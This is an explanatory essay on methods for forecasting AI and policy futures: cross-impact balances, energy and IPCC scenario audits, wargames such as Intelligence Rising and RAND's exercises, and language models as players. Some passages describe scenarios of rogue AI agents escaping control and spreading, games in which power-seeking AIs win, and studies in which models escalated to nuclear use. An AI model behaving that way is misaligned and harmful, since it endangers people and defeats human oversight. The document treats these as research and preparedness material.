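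Many people who write scenarios would rather not give them probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) reports that the first scenario planners at the oil company Shell firmly opposed doing so, and that very few scenario analysts have used either cross-impact analysis or probabilities to generate forecasts. The energy study uses a version of cross-impact analysis that suits these writers better, because it scores how strongly developments promote or hinder each other and looks for combinations that fit together, without estimating how likely they are.

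## Cross-impact balances and consistent scenarios

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balances, a version of cross-impact analysis without probabilities, in 2001 and published a detailed account in 2006. Critics had complained that earlier cross-impact methods built complex calculations on experts' opinions, but his method needs only addition and comparison.

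### How the method works

The analyst first chooses the factors that matter, which Weimer-Jehle calls descriptors, and lists a few alternative states for each. Public opinion about AI could be a descriptor with the states "alarmed" and "indifferent". Experts then judge how strongly each state of one descriptor directly promotes or hinders each state of the others. The scale usually runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), and 0 means no direct influence.

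A scenario contains one state of each descriptor. To test it, the analyst adds up the scores that these chosen states give to every possible state. The scenario is consistent only if each chosen state has the highest total within its own descriptor. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, writes this rule as

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) for every descriptor j and every state l

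where zᵢ is the chosen state of descriptor i, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score it gives to state l of descriptor j. A state that ties for the highest total also passes.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates the rule with five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. In one scenario, Helen agrees, while Max and Nancy disagree. Helen's opinion adds 2 to the total for Nancy agreeing and Max's subtracts 1, so agreeing gets +1 and disagreeing gets −1. The scenario is inconsistent because Nancy disagrees even though agreeing has the higher total. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. Everybody is indifferent in one, and in the other Nancy and Max agree while the other three disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly.

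A consistent scenario is a Nash equilibrium, which in game theory is a situation where no player can do better by changing only their own move. The descriptors correspond to players, their states to moves, and the totals to payoffs. Descriptors such as public opinion have no goals, so a "payoff" here is just the experts' view of how strongly circumstances push a descriptor toward a given state. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium unless the players choose at random, and a matrix can likewise have no consistent scenario. The consistency rule also considers only one change at a time, so it doesn't cover changes that people make together, such as a treaty under which two governments tighten their rules on the same day.

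### An example with no consistent scenario

The illustrative scores below describe a simple relationship between AI progress, public opinion and regulation. Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Alarmed public | Indifferent public | Strict rules | Light rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | – | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow progress | – | – | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
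| Alarmed public | 0 | 0 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Indifferent public | 0 | 0 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Strict rules | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Light rules | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

A static forecast would combine fast progress with an indifferent public and light rules. Fast progress fits, because light rules give it a total of +2, and light rules fit, because an indifferent public gives them +1. But fast progress gives an alarmed public +2 and an indifferent one −2, so the forecast is inconsistent. The test also shows that the forecaster left out the public's response.

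None of the other seven combinations is consistent either. If progress is fast, the public has to be alarmed, so the rules have to be strict, so progress has to be slow. If progress is slow, the public has to be indifferent, so the rules have to be light, so progress has to be fast.

To search for a consistent scenario, an analyst can start from any combination, switch every descriptor that fails the test to its highest-scoring state, and repeat. In Weimer-Jehle's group of acquaintances, this leads from the scenario in which Nancy disagrees to a consistent one in five rounds. From the static forecast about AI, it goes round in a circle:

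| Step | Progress | Public | Rules | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | Indifferent | Light | The public becomes alarmed |
| 1 | Fast | Alarmed | Light | Parliament makes the rules strict |
| 2 | Fast | Alarmed | Strict | Progress slows |
| 3 | Slow | Alarmed | Strict | The public loses interest |
| 4 | Slow | Indifferent | Strict | Parliament relaxes the rules |
| 5 | Slow | Indifferent | Light | Progress speeds up, back to step 0 |

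This is a dampening response that never settles, because its success removes the reason for it, as in Wlezien's thermostat model.

The two combinations missing from the table are fast progress with an indifferent public and strict rules, and the opposite on all three descriptors. They alternate forever, but only because the analyst updates all three descriptors at once. If the analyst updated any one of them first, either combination would join the six-step cycle.

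The lack of a stable outcome also depends on which states the analyst chooses. Suppose each descriptor had a middle state (moderate progress, mild concern, moderate rules) that did not push the others. With all three in the middle, every total would be zero, and the scenario would count as consistent because ties are allowed. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room near one temperature, but a model with only the states "hot" and "cold" would show the room switching endlessly between them.

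### Adding rivalry between countries

Now suppose intense rivalry between countries, like the American race with China in many AI scenarios, is a fixed outside condition that gives light rules +3 and strict rules −3. With an alarmed public, strict rules now total 2 − 3 = −1 and light rules total −2 + 3 = +1, so the rules stay light whatever the public thinks. Light rules keep progress fast, and fast progress keeps the public alarmed. This combination is now the only consistent scenario.

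The static forecast is still wrong, but only about public opinion. Its author would correctly expect light rules, though for the wrong reason, since the rules stay light despite the public wanting stricter ones. This would matter as soon as the rivalry eased, because the loop would restart at step 1 and parliament would tighten the rules.

The exact scores matter more when several influences act on the same descriptor. Without rivalry, each descriptor responds to only one other, so only the signs matter, and replacing every 2 with a 3 would change nothing. More generally, Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying all the scores a descriptor receives by the same positive number never changes the result. But when public opinion and rivalry both act on the rules, their relative strength decides the outcome. If rivalry scored 2 instead of 3, strict and light rules would tie and the scenario would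 only just pass. If it scored 1, public opinion would outweigh it and the cycle would return. If one expert gives rivalry a 3 and another gives it a 1, averaging their scores produces a tie that neither expert believes in.

Experts may also disagree about the direction of an influence. An expert who thinks strict rules slightly speed up progress, because customers trust regulated AI more, might replace the −2 and +2 in that row with +1 and −1. Without rivalry, the only consistent scenario would then be fast progress, an alarmed public and strict rules. All of these experts could fill in the matrix carefully and get a clear answer. Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, supports using the method for climate scenarios but warns that its formality can hide the influence of the experts' worldviews. Some researchers have run the analysis separately for each view, which at least makes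 the disagreement visible.

### What the scores can express

Unlike a matrix of conditional probabilities, a cross-impact matrix can show an AI incident promoting a licensing law that hinders incidents, because the two scores are separate judgements about cause and effect. Such one-way or opposing influences make cycles possible. Weimer-Jehle proves that if the two states in every pair affect each other equally, at least one consistent scenario always exists.

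The method can also handle the law for which pairwise probabilities gave the wrong result, which passes if and only if an incident occurs and parliament favours regulation. Experts can give the law +1 for each condition that holds and −2 for each that doesn't, with the opposite scores for having no law. The law then totals +2 and passes if both conditions hold, but totals −1 and fails if only one does. With enough extra descriptors, the method can in principle represent any system with a finite number of states, which Weimer-Jehle shows by building the basic operations of a computer from such scores. In practice, few experts asked about one pair at a time would think to score the absence of an incident twice as strongly as its presence.

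### An audit of the IPCC's emissions scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published scenarios for the world's greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios followed four storylines about population, wealth, technology and cooperation between countries. The IPCC deliberately left out new climate policies, so the scenarios projected emissions on the condition that governments adopted none. It presented the scenarios as equally plausible, and climate researchers used them for years.

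Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balances to check whether the IPCC's four storylines were internally consistent. They scored how the scenarios' elements influence one another, had a computer rank a very large number of combinations by consistency, and checked where the IPCC's scenarios ranked. The four storylines varied widely in consistency, and the set contained too few futures with very high carbon emissions.

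Vanessa Schweizer began the audit as a doctoral student, partly because past long-term forecasts of American energy demand had been nearly 75 percent too high on average. She hoped experts would be less overconfident if they judged small parts of a question separately. In the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, she explains that some of the IPCC's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends that could last, while others described unstable conditions that could only be temporary.

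She also changed some of the scores to see which results held. The low-emission A1T scenarios became much more consistent when she strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on energy. A world that moved to clean energy with little help from policy was harder to reconcile with the other assumptions. The futures with the highest emissions, some perhaps beyond anything in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed the scores. Schweizer recommended making energy and emissions policies explicit parts of future scenarios. She thought forecasters had missed important futures because they imagined worlds too much like the present.

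She noted that her result fitted observations from the 2000s, when emissions were rising as fast as in the IPCC's highest scenarios. This is weak evidence for the method because researchers published those observations between 2006 and 2008, before she finished the work in 2010. Emissions have since grown much more slowly. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature that the highest-emission scenario in common use, which required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, was becoming less plausible every year.

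The audit could still have been right about consistency, since a rich world that runs on coal might well sustain itself even if cheap solar power makes such a world unlikely. But cheap solar power may also have changed the scores, because economic growth no longer promotes coal as strongly as it did in 2010. Lucas's criticism applies here too, because the matrix fixes the strength of each response at the level the experts chose when they filled it in.

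### Energy scenarios that include society

To calculate which power stations a country would need in 2050, engineers have to assume how many people will live there, how they will travel and what the government will allow. Song, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency*, point out that many plans for cutting emissions combine very fast construction with stable policy and broad public acceptance. Each assumption may be reasonable by itself, but fast construction can provoke public opposition. They propose discarding inconsistent combinations before running an energy model.

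A socio-technical energy scenario combines a story about society with a numerical energy model. Traditionally, a group of experts or interested parties writes the story after a discussion. Cross-impact balances replace part of that discussion with a matrix of scores and a computer search. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual size of the matrix as 10 to 20 descriptors with two to four states each. Fifteen descriptors with three states each would allow more than 14 million combinations and require up to 1,890 scores, though many would be zero.

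Weimer-Jehle took part in a study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050 that used 39 descriptors. Even with only two states each, these would allow about 550 billion combinations. The team brought in 65 researchers from 32 institutions to help build the societal scenarios. When an expert's judgement differed strongly from the others', the team shared the opposing arguments and let the expert reconsider. The experts then either moved closer together or better understood why they disagreed. The analysis produced 1,725 storylines for statistical work, and the team examined four in detail. Two energy models then provided figures for energy demand, the share of renewables and carbon dioxide emissions.

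The team concluded that developments in society and in the energy system depend significantly on each other, and used the scenarios to look for social conditions that could endanger the transition. The general conclusion is unsurprising, but an energy model alone could not have provided a list of particular social risks. The storylines lacked some of the numbers the energy models needed, so the modellers had to fill the gaps using their own interpretation of each story.

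Information also tends to flow only from the storyline to the energy model. If the model calculates very high electricity prices, for example, those prices ought to change public opinion in the storyline. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues report that the standard procedure includes revising the story after the model is run, but that researchers rarely do this, though they often recommend it. Without this revision, a study can start with a consistent society and still make the static-world error, because the society does not respond to the model's results.

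### What users say about the method

For the same review, Weimer-Jehle and colleagues collected statements about cross-impact balances from 13 reports and sorted them into seven promises and seven challenges. Users hoped for more consistent storylines, a fuller range of futures, more transparent reasoning and less subjectivity. They also expected new insights, a lasting record of what the experts believed, and easier cooperation between disciplines, but nobody seems to have promised more accurate forecasts.

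Some evidence suggests that cross-impact balances give a fuller range of scenarios. In a few cases, researchers compared the method's scenarios with ones a group had written by discussion, and the method regularly produced futures the group had overlooked. The method can also help by narrowing the range. In a study of steel production costs in China and Germany, the consistency test removed combinations of assumptions that would have led to misleading conclusions.

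Most of the challenges concern the work involved. Filling in a matrix takes a lot of time, so analysts limit the number of descriptors and leave out somewhat less important factors. They can reduce this problem by linking several smaller matrices, as a study of German households did with separate ones for the world, the country and the household sector. Inexperienced participants can misjudge what a score means. In one project, one group of experts adopted the method easily and another was reluctant. When a group has to agree on a single score, the result may reflect a majority vote or the influence of its most powerful members. Users also warned that the method can't replace numerical models, has trouble with relationships between three factors, and needs other methods to choose the descriptors and select among the resulting scenarios.

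The consistency test may also remove futures people ought to discuss. A city's residents, for example, might want a future that is inconsistent under present conditions. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues suggest letting the residents describe that future first, then using the matrix to identify the obstacles to it.

These opinions come from people who chose to use or study the method, in a review led by its inventor. They are good evidence of what using the method is like, and the complaints about time are especially credible. They are much weaker evidence that its scenarios are better guides to the future.

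### Consistency and probability

Song and colleagues treat consistency as separate from likelihood, feasibility and cost, so a consistent scenario may be very unlikely. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre that applies the method to interacting global crises, describes it in its guide *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* as a way to identify "possible stable futures". Calling a future stable means that it would last if the world reached it, not that the world will reach it.

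Counting how many starting combinations lead to each outcome doesn't give the outcomes' probabilities, because the counts can depend on the rule the analyst uses to update the descriptors. In the AI example without rivalry, six of the eight starting combinations lead to the long cycle and two to the short one, which would mean odds of three to one if the counts were probabilities. But if the analyst changes only the descriptor furthest from its best state at each step (or several, if they tie), all eight lead to the long cycle. Weimer-Jehle notes that different updating rules always give the same consistent scenarios but may give different counts.

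Inconsistent scenarios can also come true for a while. The static forecast of fast progress, an indifferent public and light rules may describe a country accurately for several years if the public is slow to notice the progress. In the bank fraud model, the insurer failed during such a period, before the banks had responded. A forecaster who discarded every inconsistent combination would miss that period, which may be the only time when irreversible harm could occur. For such dangers, the consistency test is more useful for finding out what is likely to change next than for deciding which scenarios to ignore.

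The steps in the cycle have no length, so the method doesn't show how long such a period would last. Weimer-Jehle's partial remedy is to sort the descriptors by speed and always change the fastest one first, which gives an order of events but no dates. Other researchers have tried to describe paths instead of end states. *How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures* (Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer, 2019) uses a small matrix to show trends that change direction, whereas energy forecasters often extend a straight line. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) extends the method to several successive periods. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the Stuttgart group that maintains the method's software, lists a current project on scenarios with several stages and sudden disruptions.

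Timing matters even in the small AI example. Suppose public opinion shifts within months but parliament needs three years to pass a law. The country would then spend most of the first half of the cycle at step 1, with fast progress, an alarmed public and light rules. The same combination is the only consistent scenario when rivalry is intense. Someone who saw only those three facts could not tell whether a strict law was on its way or whether rivalry would keep blocking it. They would also have to look at what legislators were doing and whether fear of the rival country was stopping them.

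## Wargames and tabletop exercises

In a wargame or tabletop exercise, people play the president, ministers and company heads. During the game, they have to settle questions that the scores in a cross-impact matrix fix in advance, such as whether fear of a rival country outweighs public opinion.

The designer gives each player or team a role, goals and some information that the others lack. In each turn the players bargain and decide what to do. A facilitator then works out the consequences, tells the players and starts the next turn from the changed situation. An institution's response is therefore a decision that somebody made in a hurry with partial information, and the other players have to deal with it.

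Prussian officers were already using such games to teach strategy in the late eighteenth century, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019). Drawing on earlier research, the paper recommends role-play for problems in which several parties are in conflict, their decisions affect each other, and nobody has a good list of the options. It adds that large changes should be likely for role-play to be worth using, since a forecaster who expects small ones can extend past trends. AI policy meets all these conditions.

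The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to them. Someone who writes a scenario or fills in a matrix alone has this problem with every actor in it. In an exercise, other people play those actors and may think of things the author would miss.

For example, in an online game of Intelligence Rising, which simulates a race to build advanced AI, the American and Chinese teams were negotiating a treaty. The Chinese player posted an amended draft that no longer contained China's promise not to hack, and the American player, who had minutes left, signed without noticing. China kept building up its cyber power and later used it to attack the American company Alphabet. Few people writing a scenario about superintelligence would have thought to include a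 negotiator overlooking a change to a treaty.

### One round of Intelligence Rising

A group of academics has been developing Intelligence Rising since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a slide deck for players, gives the rules of one version. Four teams play the United States, China, Alphabet and the Chinese technology company Tencent. Each team has a certain amount of hard power, soft power, cyber power, budget and "AI talent" (researchers). The round below is invented but follows those rules.

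At the start of the exercise, the American team wants a law on AI safety. Alphabet offers to support the law publicly if the government makes it easier to hire researchers from abroad, and the Americans agree.

Each team then chooses two actions, at least one of which must be public, and assigns all its talent to research or to developing products. The Americans publicly spend soft power on the safety law and secretly use cyber power to find out what Tencent is building. Alphabet backs the law, spends some of its budget on hiring, and puts three units of talent into a general language model.

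Now the facilitator rolls the dice. Avin and colleagues describe a version in which each unit of talent gives a project one die, and in the slides a 5 or 6 counts as a success. If Alphabet needs one success, its chance with three dice is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. If it succeeds, its paper on the model attracts another unit of talent, and in later rounds it can develop a product that raises its budget or an automated propaganda tool that raises its soft power. The facilitator also rolls for the law and the spying.

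Finally, the facilitator tells the teams what has happened before the next round starts. For example, Congress may have passed a weakened version of the law, and Tencent may have discovered the spying, which lowers global stability by one point. If stability reaches zero, everyone loses. A round takes about half an hour, and a game has four to six rounds. At the end of the game, the facilitator reveals the secret moves, and the players discuss what surprised them and which decisions they disagree with.

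The players decided to seek a law and what to trade for it, and a dice roll determined whether they got it. But the facilitator decided that Congress would weaken the law and that voters would not mind. One person therefore has to improvise much of society's response to AI in such a game.

### What 43 games taught the facilitators

In 2024 the developers of Intelligence Rising summarised the lessons of 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours of play in total. They relied on the reflections of three facilitators, so their findings are informed impressions rather than counts of how often something happened.

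The facilitators reported that governments' policies tended to be slow and reactive. Elections disrupted plans, and international agreements were fragile. Companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI but did not stop it, and made the world less stable. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States".

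The rules may explain some of these findings. In the version described in the slides, a team wins if one of its powers is at least three points above everyone else's for a full turn, or if it safely develops an AI that transforms the world. Teams that win by getting ahead will tend to race. Avin and colleagues had earlier noticed that players in almost all games kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even after it had proved dangerous. But the rules in the slides require each team to use all its talent every round. If the earlier version had the same rule, players could choose safety research but could not do less research overall.

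The game with the missing line shows how rules can also affect agreements. Over six years of game time, the American team persuaded all the main players to stop most work on making AI more capable and to study safety instead. Companies that no player controlled continued the work. China then came close to winning through cyber power, and the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's breaking the treaty to develop cyber weapons. Alphabet also tried to build human-level AI, and China attacked its headquarters. The American player later wrote that they regretted compromising so easily and wished for a version of the game that everybody could win together, which the rules did not allow.

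The players' agreement to a treaty is more informative than its collapse, because the rules gave them no direct reward for reaching one. Results that go against a game's incentives are generally better evidence than results that follow them.

Nobody plays the public in the standard game. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on powerful actors and left out marginalised ones. In their example of a final state of the world, from a game that ended in 2035, unemployment is 17.1 percent and people are mostly content, thanks to a universal basic income. Three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator decided the effects of their actions. In the game with the treaty, Alphabet's breach led to riots and helped a new president win the American election, although no player had cast a vote or organised a protest.

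The finding that elections are disruptive therefore partly reflects how facilitators imagine voters. It is better evidence of how governments and companies respond when an election goes against them, because players chose those responses.

Other designers have let people outside government and the AI companies play. In September 2025, nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw for a wargame about human-level AI. Moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode their campaigns, and mass mobilisation struggled against political crackdowns. This was a single game, but it tested whether ordinary campaigning would still work, which a game played only by presidents and chief executives could not do.

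### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a shorter exercise in which 10 to 16 people play the president's most senior security advisers in a two-hour meeting about an AI crisis. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. The players hear the news, discuss what to recommend, and then receive more news, which is usually worse. RAND's Rich Girven, who describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by the autumn of 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of playing time in total.

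RAND ran the scenario Two Moonshots six times. In it, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. An American company then says it already has AGI and asks for government help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players often wanted to put more money into AI and relax energy rules, both of which would amplify AI's effects.

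Players also stressed that the government needed to understand advanced AI at home and abroad and to have a framework for working with the companies that build it. They disagreed about how to respond to China. Players who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who worried more about AI's dangers were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

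This makes the exercise more useful to a forecaster than an average recommendation, because it suggests that the government's response would depend heavily on which of these beliefs the president's advisers held. A forecaster can look for evidence of those beliefs in speeches and appointments.

RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times from the spring of 2025. In it, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in every run first wanted to know who was responsible. If China had attacked, they would have prepared for a conflict over Taiwan. If the AI was acting alone, they needed China's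 help to lock down networks. They did not think they could do both.

In every run, players also feared further attacks and wanted to shut down the affected machines, but doubted that the government could. Here too, nobody played the public, but in two of the four runs players discussed how the public would react, including whether people would act on their own.

Smith and colleagues list who took part, which few designers do. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Eleven of the officials were in the same run. Many invitations went to people who already worked on AI policy or had shown interest in it. A real crisis meeting might include several people who had never thought about AI escaping human control, and they might take much longer to believe it.

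The players also represented a department's interests but otherwise used their own judgement, and did not have to imitate a specific official. Their choices are therefore better evidence of what well-informed people think a government should do than of what a particular administration would do.

The format also leaves out some of society's response. The second turn is scripted, so the AI agents spread the same way whatever the players recommended in the first. Players were told to assume that politics and technology 12 to 18 months ahead would look much as they did at the time. Within that period, the real government blacklisted Anthropic, ordered a framework for early access to new AI models, and signed a safety accord with six companies. The assumption is legitimate as a stated condition, but each run is then a projection that depends on it.

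The order of June 2026 partly met one of the players' wishes, which was for the government to be able to analyse AI models quickly, perhaps in partnership with AI companies. The exercises deserve only modest credit for this, because experts outside them had long been asking for the same thing.

Later RAND exercises have brought in more people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The players' top priority was better systems for detecting new diseases early. In terms of the bank fraud model, they wanted to shorten the lag before anyone responds.

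The strongest evidence on lags comes from Europe, where RAND ran exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Between fifteen and twenty people in each country played members of the Cabinet. In the scenario, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), criminals are using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has funded the company that makes it. In the second turn, a rival publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download, with few safeguards.

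The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They hesitated to act against a company their government had promoted, since that meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. They also had to rely on the company's account of how dangerous its model was. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. Once the second model was out, the government lost the influence it had over the first.

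These are plausible reasons for a slow response, and the players were people who might have to make such decisions. But the designers wrote the government's investment and the second model into the scenario, so the exercises show how officials struggle with a conflict of interest, but not how often governments will have one.

Business and civil society are still mostly missing from these crisis meetings. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) think governments alone are unlikely to manage AI's risks in time, so their paper, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, examines what such groups could do, drawing partly on five tabletop exercises.

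### A competent government, in two versions

The AI Futures Project runs exercises based on the fast progress in AI 2027. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that someone from the AI 2027 team guides players as they explore endings beyond the two in the published story. Players take the parts of governments, AI companies and the AI safety community, and one plays the AIs, whose goals are drawn from a range that includes friendly, hostile and mixed ones.

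One participant has compared two of these games. In the first, as in AI 2040, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government had those qualities instead, everyone else behaved as usual, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed this to the two governments' very different bargaining positions. When America proposes a pause, it offers to give up a race it is winning, so China gains from almost any deal. China had nothing comparable to offer. Even an economic partner like Brazil would not support its proposal, for fear of opposing the United States. China also had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived. Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on.

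If this is right, a good response from the government with the most computing power matters more than a good response from just any government. But each kind of game was played only once. The AIs' goals also differed between games, and in the second the AIs happened to have a strong drive to seek power. A fair test would involve playing both versions many times with different people while keeping the AIs' goals the same.

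The second game produced a response that few forecasters would have listed. A missile attack meant to slow AI down destroyed many of the world's data centres. New chips then made up a larger share of the remaining computing power. This made Taiwan, which produces most of those chips, even more important, and two nuclear powers were already in dispute over it.

These exercises are somewhat circular. About 25 of them informed AI 2027, and later ones assume its rate of progress. If players keep finding that governments have no time to react, that is largely because the designers chose such a fast pace. Agreement between the exercises and AI 2027 is therefore not independent support for either.

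A game's quality also depends on how well the facilitator can judge unusual moves. One player who played a six-hour AI Futures exercise and a 90-minute one from another group thought the two were about equally informative. In both, the player wished for realistic reactions to creative strategies instead of quick guesses by a busy facilitator.

Facilitators can also overrule a result they dislike. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank 16 American ships with a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, because thousands of real troops were waiting to train. The rest of the exercise therefore provided little evidence of how such a war would go.

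### Does role-play predict decisions?

The best evidence that role-play can predict comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green, who compared it with other methods in a 2002 article in the International Journal of Forecasting. He disguised six real conflicts, such as a pay dispute between nurses and their employer, so that people would not recognise them. Some participants, mostly students, took the roles of the two sides and acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Others read the same description and predicted the outcome. Green also asked experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. Everyone chose their answers from a short list.

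| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |

The people who relied on unaided judgement did about as well as they would have by guessing. In 2011 Green and the marketing scholar J. Scott Armstrong tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes by asking people to think through each side's position in nine conflicts without acting it out. Students got 33 percent right and more experienced participants, from a naval postgraduate school, got 31 percent, against 28 percent for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts got 60 percent. Avin and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of working out alone how several people with different goals will react to each other.

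A writer who imagines how Congress, China and an AI company will each behave is doing what those unsuccessful participants did. Green's results are a good reason to have several people act out the crucial decisions in a scenario before publishing it.

Commentators in the same journal questioned the comparison with game theory. Green had tested game theorists, who could forecast by any method they liked, so the 37 percent doesn't measure how well a formal model would have done. Only 21 took part, a small fraction of those he had approached, and they worked alone while the role-players worked in groups.

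Whether the 64 percent applies to AI is more doubtful. Green's conflicts mostly had two sides, a clear dispute and a decision due soon. He also gave people a list of possible decisions that included the right one, whereas the main reason to hold an AI exercise is that nobody has such a list. Accuracy varied a lot between conflicts. In the hardest, a protest by Dutch artists who had occupied a museum, role-players chose the right outcome only 29 percent of the time. Much of the supporting research also comes from Green, Armstrong and a few collaborators.

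If players got each decision right 64 percent of the time, they would get all of five independent decisions right in about 11 percent of games (0.64⁵). Role-play is therefore more promising for forecasting one well-defined decision, such as whether a government would order a company to withdraw a model, than for forecasting the state of the world in 2035.

Green also combined many role-plays of each conflict, which AI exercises seldom do. Even if only half of all possible groups would seek China's help in a scenario, all four groups in a four-run exercise would do so one time in 16. Four identical results therefore leave a good deal of doubt, and more if the groups had the same facilitator or similar backgrounds.

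Exercises in which officials do their own jobs may predict an institution's weaknesses better than its choices. Between January and August 2019, the American health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated a new flu spreading from China. Federal agencies argued over who was in charge, and states could not find out what equipment was available. Both problems recurred when Covid arrived a few months later. A draft report had described them in October 2019, so the exercise forecast the problems well, but it hardly shortened the response lag.

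### Language models as players

Using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as players could solve the problem of too few runs. A computer can play a scenario a thousand times overnight, and nobody has to schedule time with ministers. The value of these runs depends on whether the models behave like the people they replace.

The National Security Institute at George Mason University ran an exercise in November 2025 in which fifteen military representatives from 12 NATO countries played their own side in an Arctic crisis. ChatGPT 4.0, by then an old model, played Russia and chose its moves over five turns. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, with warships to protect it. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the institute told the AI which goals and Russian institutions to give most weight to, and told it to count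 the risk of escalation against a move.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations, stopped exports of Arctic oil and released staged film of the incident. Its response divided the NATO players. Some wanted to keep up the pressure, and others wanted to hold back so as not to lose the argument in public. The players and four outside experts on Russia recognised the AI's mixture of legal claims, deniable actions and military threats.

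But the experts found the AI too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, contacted another leader personally or overreacted to a humiliation. It raised the pressure step by step, sometimes regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe blames this partly on the instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia as a set of institutions, with little about how its president takes risks. The AI also made factual mistakes. It based a "safety zone" around the platform on a convention that does not allow one, as the Latvian representative pointed out, and it offered Poland favourable terms on gas shipments, though Russia sends no gas there.

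The most serious fault for forecasting how institutions respond was probably that the AI's Russia worked too smoothly. Every ministry carried out its part immediately, with no shortages, no corruption and no officials hiding bad news from their superiors. These problems largely determine how long a real response takes, so a model that leaves them out will make governments look faster than they are. A forecaster who relied on it would tend to assume that society adapts in time.

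The institute did not run the same crisis with human experts playing Russia, so it is unknown whether they would have been more realistic. A newer model would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but it would have to work out which of Russia's habits to imitate unless someone put them in the instructions.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with language models in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, which the models then simulated. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion among the players, the simulated players agreed with each other far too readily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly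 change what it did.

In another 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries with no human players. All five models they tested tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The AI's caution in the Arctic game was therefore probably not a general trait of language models. It may have come from the penalty for escalation, the choice of model or the scenario, and rerunning the game with one of these changed at a time could show which.

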